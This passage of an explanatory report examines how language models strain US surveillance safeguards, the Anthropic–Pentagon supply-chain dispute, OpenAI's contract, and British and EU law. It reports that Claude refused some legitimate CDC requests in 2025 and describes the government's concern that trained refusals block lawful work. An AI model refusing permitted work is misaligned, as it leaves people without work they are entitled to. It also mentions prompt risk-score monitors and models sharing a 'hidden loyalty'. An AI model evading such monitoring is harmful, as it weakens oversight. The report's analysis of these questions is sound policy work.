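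Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that the government shouldn't need a separate warrant to look at information it has already collected for intelligence purposes. Lawmakers from both parties replied that the Fourth Amendment should protect Americans' messages however the government obtained them. The House passed a bill with weaker changes, which would have required an attorney to approve searches for Americans and staff to justify each one in writing. It would also have made deliberate misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. The bill had no chance of passing the Senate because hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency.

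On 5 June a vote to extend the law failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). CBS News also reported that an unrelated uproar over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence threatened the last vote. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June, as its members left for a recess. The law lapsed the next day.

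Collection continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, and its existing approvals remain in force after the law expires. The last of these should run out by June 2027. In July, Just Security reported that efforts to renew the law were under way. The court approves the procedures but doesn't decide whom the NSA targets.

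Executive Order 12333 has no expiry date, and no judge supervises collection under it. The executive branch writes the rules, which vary between agencies. The FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans, only a general requirement that its activities have a "valid purpose" and comply with the law. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence limits the purposes of bulk collection and requires agencies to consider foreigners' privacy as well, but any president can revoke it. If Section 702 ended permanently, agencies could still collect many of the same foreigners' messages abroad under Executive Order 12333, but they would lose the power to make American companies help.

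### Three safeguards that language models weaken

Intelligence agencies have rules to protect the Americans whose messages they collect while spying on foreigners. In *Just Security*, Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, argues that language models weaken three of them.

**Retention limits.** Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that keeping it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. In the past, few messages reached that official because somebody had to read them first. If a model read a million old emails and wrote a plausible reason for keeping each one, an official who spent one minute on each reason would need about eight years of full-time work to check them all. The official would probably approve them in batches, and the agency could then keep the emails indefinitely.

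**Masking.** Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and the agency records any request to reveal the name. But suppose USP1 imports machine parts to Ohio, according to one report, and spoke at a trade fair in Karachi in May, according to another. A model with access to both reports might identify him without anyone requesting his name. An analyst could then look him up in other databases.

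**Query rules.** The rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst types a term that identifies one, such as a name or email address. If the analyst instead asks a model who in Ohio has been helping the clerk's cousin find customers, the model can return an American's emails even though nobody typed his name.

Patel's point about queries is the most serious because it also undermines the public statistics. If analysts switched from typing names to asking questions, ODNI's counts of search terms could fall while the agencies read more of Americans' messages.

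A good analyst could always guess who USP1 was, so the masking problem isn't entirely new. A model makes such guesses easy, and they leave no trace unless the agency logs the model's answers. The retention problem depends on how officials behave, and they could refuse to sign what they haven't checked.

All three rules could be rewritten to cover AI systems. For example, Congress could apply the query rules to what a system returns instead of what an analyst types. Any answer that quoted or named an American would count as a search for that person, and the agency would have to record it and give a reason. This would require software that can tell who is American, which is often hard to know from an email. But agencies already have to make that judgement when they mask names, and a model could help with it.

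Patel also warns that AI could help the NSA choose many more foreign targets. Outsiders would see the number of targets rise without learning how many more Americans were affected. The scale of collection previously helped end the bulk phone records programme and a type of Section 702 collection that captured messages merely because they mentioned a target.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

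A contract can forbid uses of AI that the law allows. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the best account of what happened when a company tried this.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and kills its targets.

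That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit any lawful use.

One point of dispute was bulk data about Americans that the government can get legally, such as location records from brokers. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. He found this suspicious because the phrase covered the use that worried him most. That is one side's account, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said publicly that it had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws against spying on Americans.

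On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits on Claude. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later noted that these threats contradicted each other.

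Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed:

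| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why | Nothing suggested it would sabotage its model | It trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its motive doesn't matter |
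| Free speech | The government illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism | No violation |

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference between the laws. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said that the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

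The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

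### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes, and the text OpenAI published lists laws and policies the Pentagon must follow, including the Fourth Amendment and Executive Order 12333. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. It also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and staff with security clearances are involved.

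In his leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater". He wrote it before OpenAI added the ban, and as a competitor who had just lost a customer. The new wording covers bought data, which was central to Anthropic's dispute.

The word "intentionally" weakens the surveillance limit in OpenAI's contract. An agency that buys a city's location records to look for foreign spies will also get the movements of everyone else there. It could say that it isn't intentionally watching those people, much as the government calls its collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 "incidental". OpenAI published only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't check whether another clause deals with this.

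### Who should set the limits?

Congress and the courts already decide what surveillance is legal. The government argued that if each supplier added its own rules, what the military could do would depend on whose model it had bought, and on chief executives whom voters can't remove. The government also worried about reliability, because the military might need an exception to a supplier's limits in the middle of an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

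In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something essential while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

Michael's memo justifying the designation exaggerated Anthropic's control by claiming that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't access, change or switch off a model once it is on Pentagon systems, and can't see what people ask it. The ban on mass surveillance was only a promise in a contract. But the concern about reliability still applies without remote control, because a model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse a legitimate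 one. In 2025 the ordinary version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem.

The case against the government is that "lawful" covers too much. An agency can legally buy a city's location records, collect Americans' messages incidentally and have a model write a file on everyone in both sets. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The executive branch also writes some of the rules, such as those under Executive Order 12333, so its promise to obey the law is partly a promise to follow its own rules. Even if Anthropic's terms were unreasonable, the Pentagon could have bought another model. Instead, it tried to cut the company off from every military contractor, which could make other suppliers afraid to object.

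The government is right that companies are poorly suited to decide how much surveillance a country should have. Anthropic could change its rules under financial pressure, and those rules wouldn't bind OpenAI. That is a reason for Congress to act, but Congress couldn't agree on Section 702. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal at least makes the government's plans public. Few people outside Washington had discussed AI analysis of bulk data on Americans before this dispute.

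### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly allows agencies to intercept communications in bulk, hack in bulk, and keep large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. A minister must issue each bulk warrant, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. This is stricter than Executive Order 12333, which doesn't require a judge's approval. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly to make them easier for agencies to use, including to train AI.

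The Act has the same weakness as the American query rules. Staff normally need an extra warrant to pick out the intercepted messages of someone they know is in Britain, but only when the search is aimed at that person. A question about a subject, such as who is planning a blockade, could bring up the same messages without that warrant. The Act also describes examining material as people reading, looking at or listening to it. If a model reads a million emails and shows an analyst ten, the agency could argue that it examined only ten.

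In a 2021 case against Britain, the European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception as a process that intrudes more on privacy at each step, from the first capture to an analyst's examination. That reasoning assumes most messages never reach the later steps. If an AI model examines every message as it arrives, the most intrusive step may come at the beginning.

The EU's AI Act bans indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet to build face databases. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on a profile of them. But it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. Governments had an interest in this exemption, and also a legal reason for it, because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. An intelligence agency could use a system for national security that the police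 are banned from using. If the police used the agency's system for an ordinary criminal case, the Act would apply to them.

Other EU law still restrains intelligence agencies. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that EU privacy rules apply when a government orders phone companies to store or hand over data, even for national security. So European law, much like American law, controls agencies' access to data more than it controls what their AI does with it.

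### Proposed remedies

| Remedy | Stage it would limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants for bought data | Access | Doesn't cover what agencies collect themselves |
| Warrants to search for Americans | Reading | A model can find people without using their names |
| Disclosure of AI use | None directly | Agencies can classify the details |
| Audit logs | Reading and linking | Useless unless someone independent checks them |
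| Limits in models or contracts | Reading, linking and prediction | The government can switch suppliers |

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban agencies from buying location data, the contents of messages and some other records without a court order. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate didn't. The Act would be the easiest of these remedies to enforce because purchases leave contracts and invoices. It would also protect people however good AI became, since a model can't analyse records an agency doesn't have.

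The Government Surveillance Reform Act is broader. The version introduced in 2023 would have required warrants for most searches for Americans in Section 702 data and for buying their data, with exceptions for emergencies. Intelligence officials say a warrant rule would slow them down. Some evidence supports this, since the FBI uses thousands of search terms for Americans a year, while the surveillance court normally handles a few hundred traditional warrant applications. But agents would presumably not run many of those searches if they had to justify them to a judge, and reducing such searches is part of the rule's purpose. Patel supports the bill but says that Congress also has to deal with language models. A warrant rule that applied only to names and email addresses would push analysts towards using a model instead.

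She wants agencies to disclose how their models are trained and how well they perform, and to show that the rules on retention, masking and searches still work when analysts use them. The last requirement is the most useful because agencies could test it. An inspector could add fictional Americans to a database, have analysts ask a model ordinary questions, and count how often its answers revealed one of them without leaving a record. The agency could publish the result without revealing secrets. The inspector would have to be independent, though. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to start new investigations.

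Audit logs could record every question, every message the model retrieved and every answer. They would be more useful than the old records of search terms because they would show what analysts saw. Part of the technology already exists in the government version of Claude, which has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything, but an inspector with access to the scores could use them to choose which prompts to review first. A model could check the logs, but it should come from a different supplier, because models from the same supplier might share a blind spot or a hidden loyalty.

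Limits built into a model are harder to ignore than limits in a contract, but the appeals court's ruling makes them riskier for the supplier. The court treated training Claude to refuse tasks as a form of manipulation, so a company that builds a ban on mass surveillance into its model gives the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude that company. If the ban is only in the contract, the company relies on its customer's honesty. Congress could remove this dilemma by requiring the same limits in every model that agencies buy. No supplier would then lose business by refusing to allow mass surveillance, and elected politicians would have set the policy, as the Pentagon says they should.

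These American proposals would do little for the clerk in Karachi, because they mainly protect Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Foreigners have to rely on their own governments' laws, on encryption, and on orders that a president can revoke.
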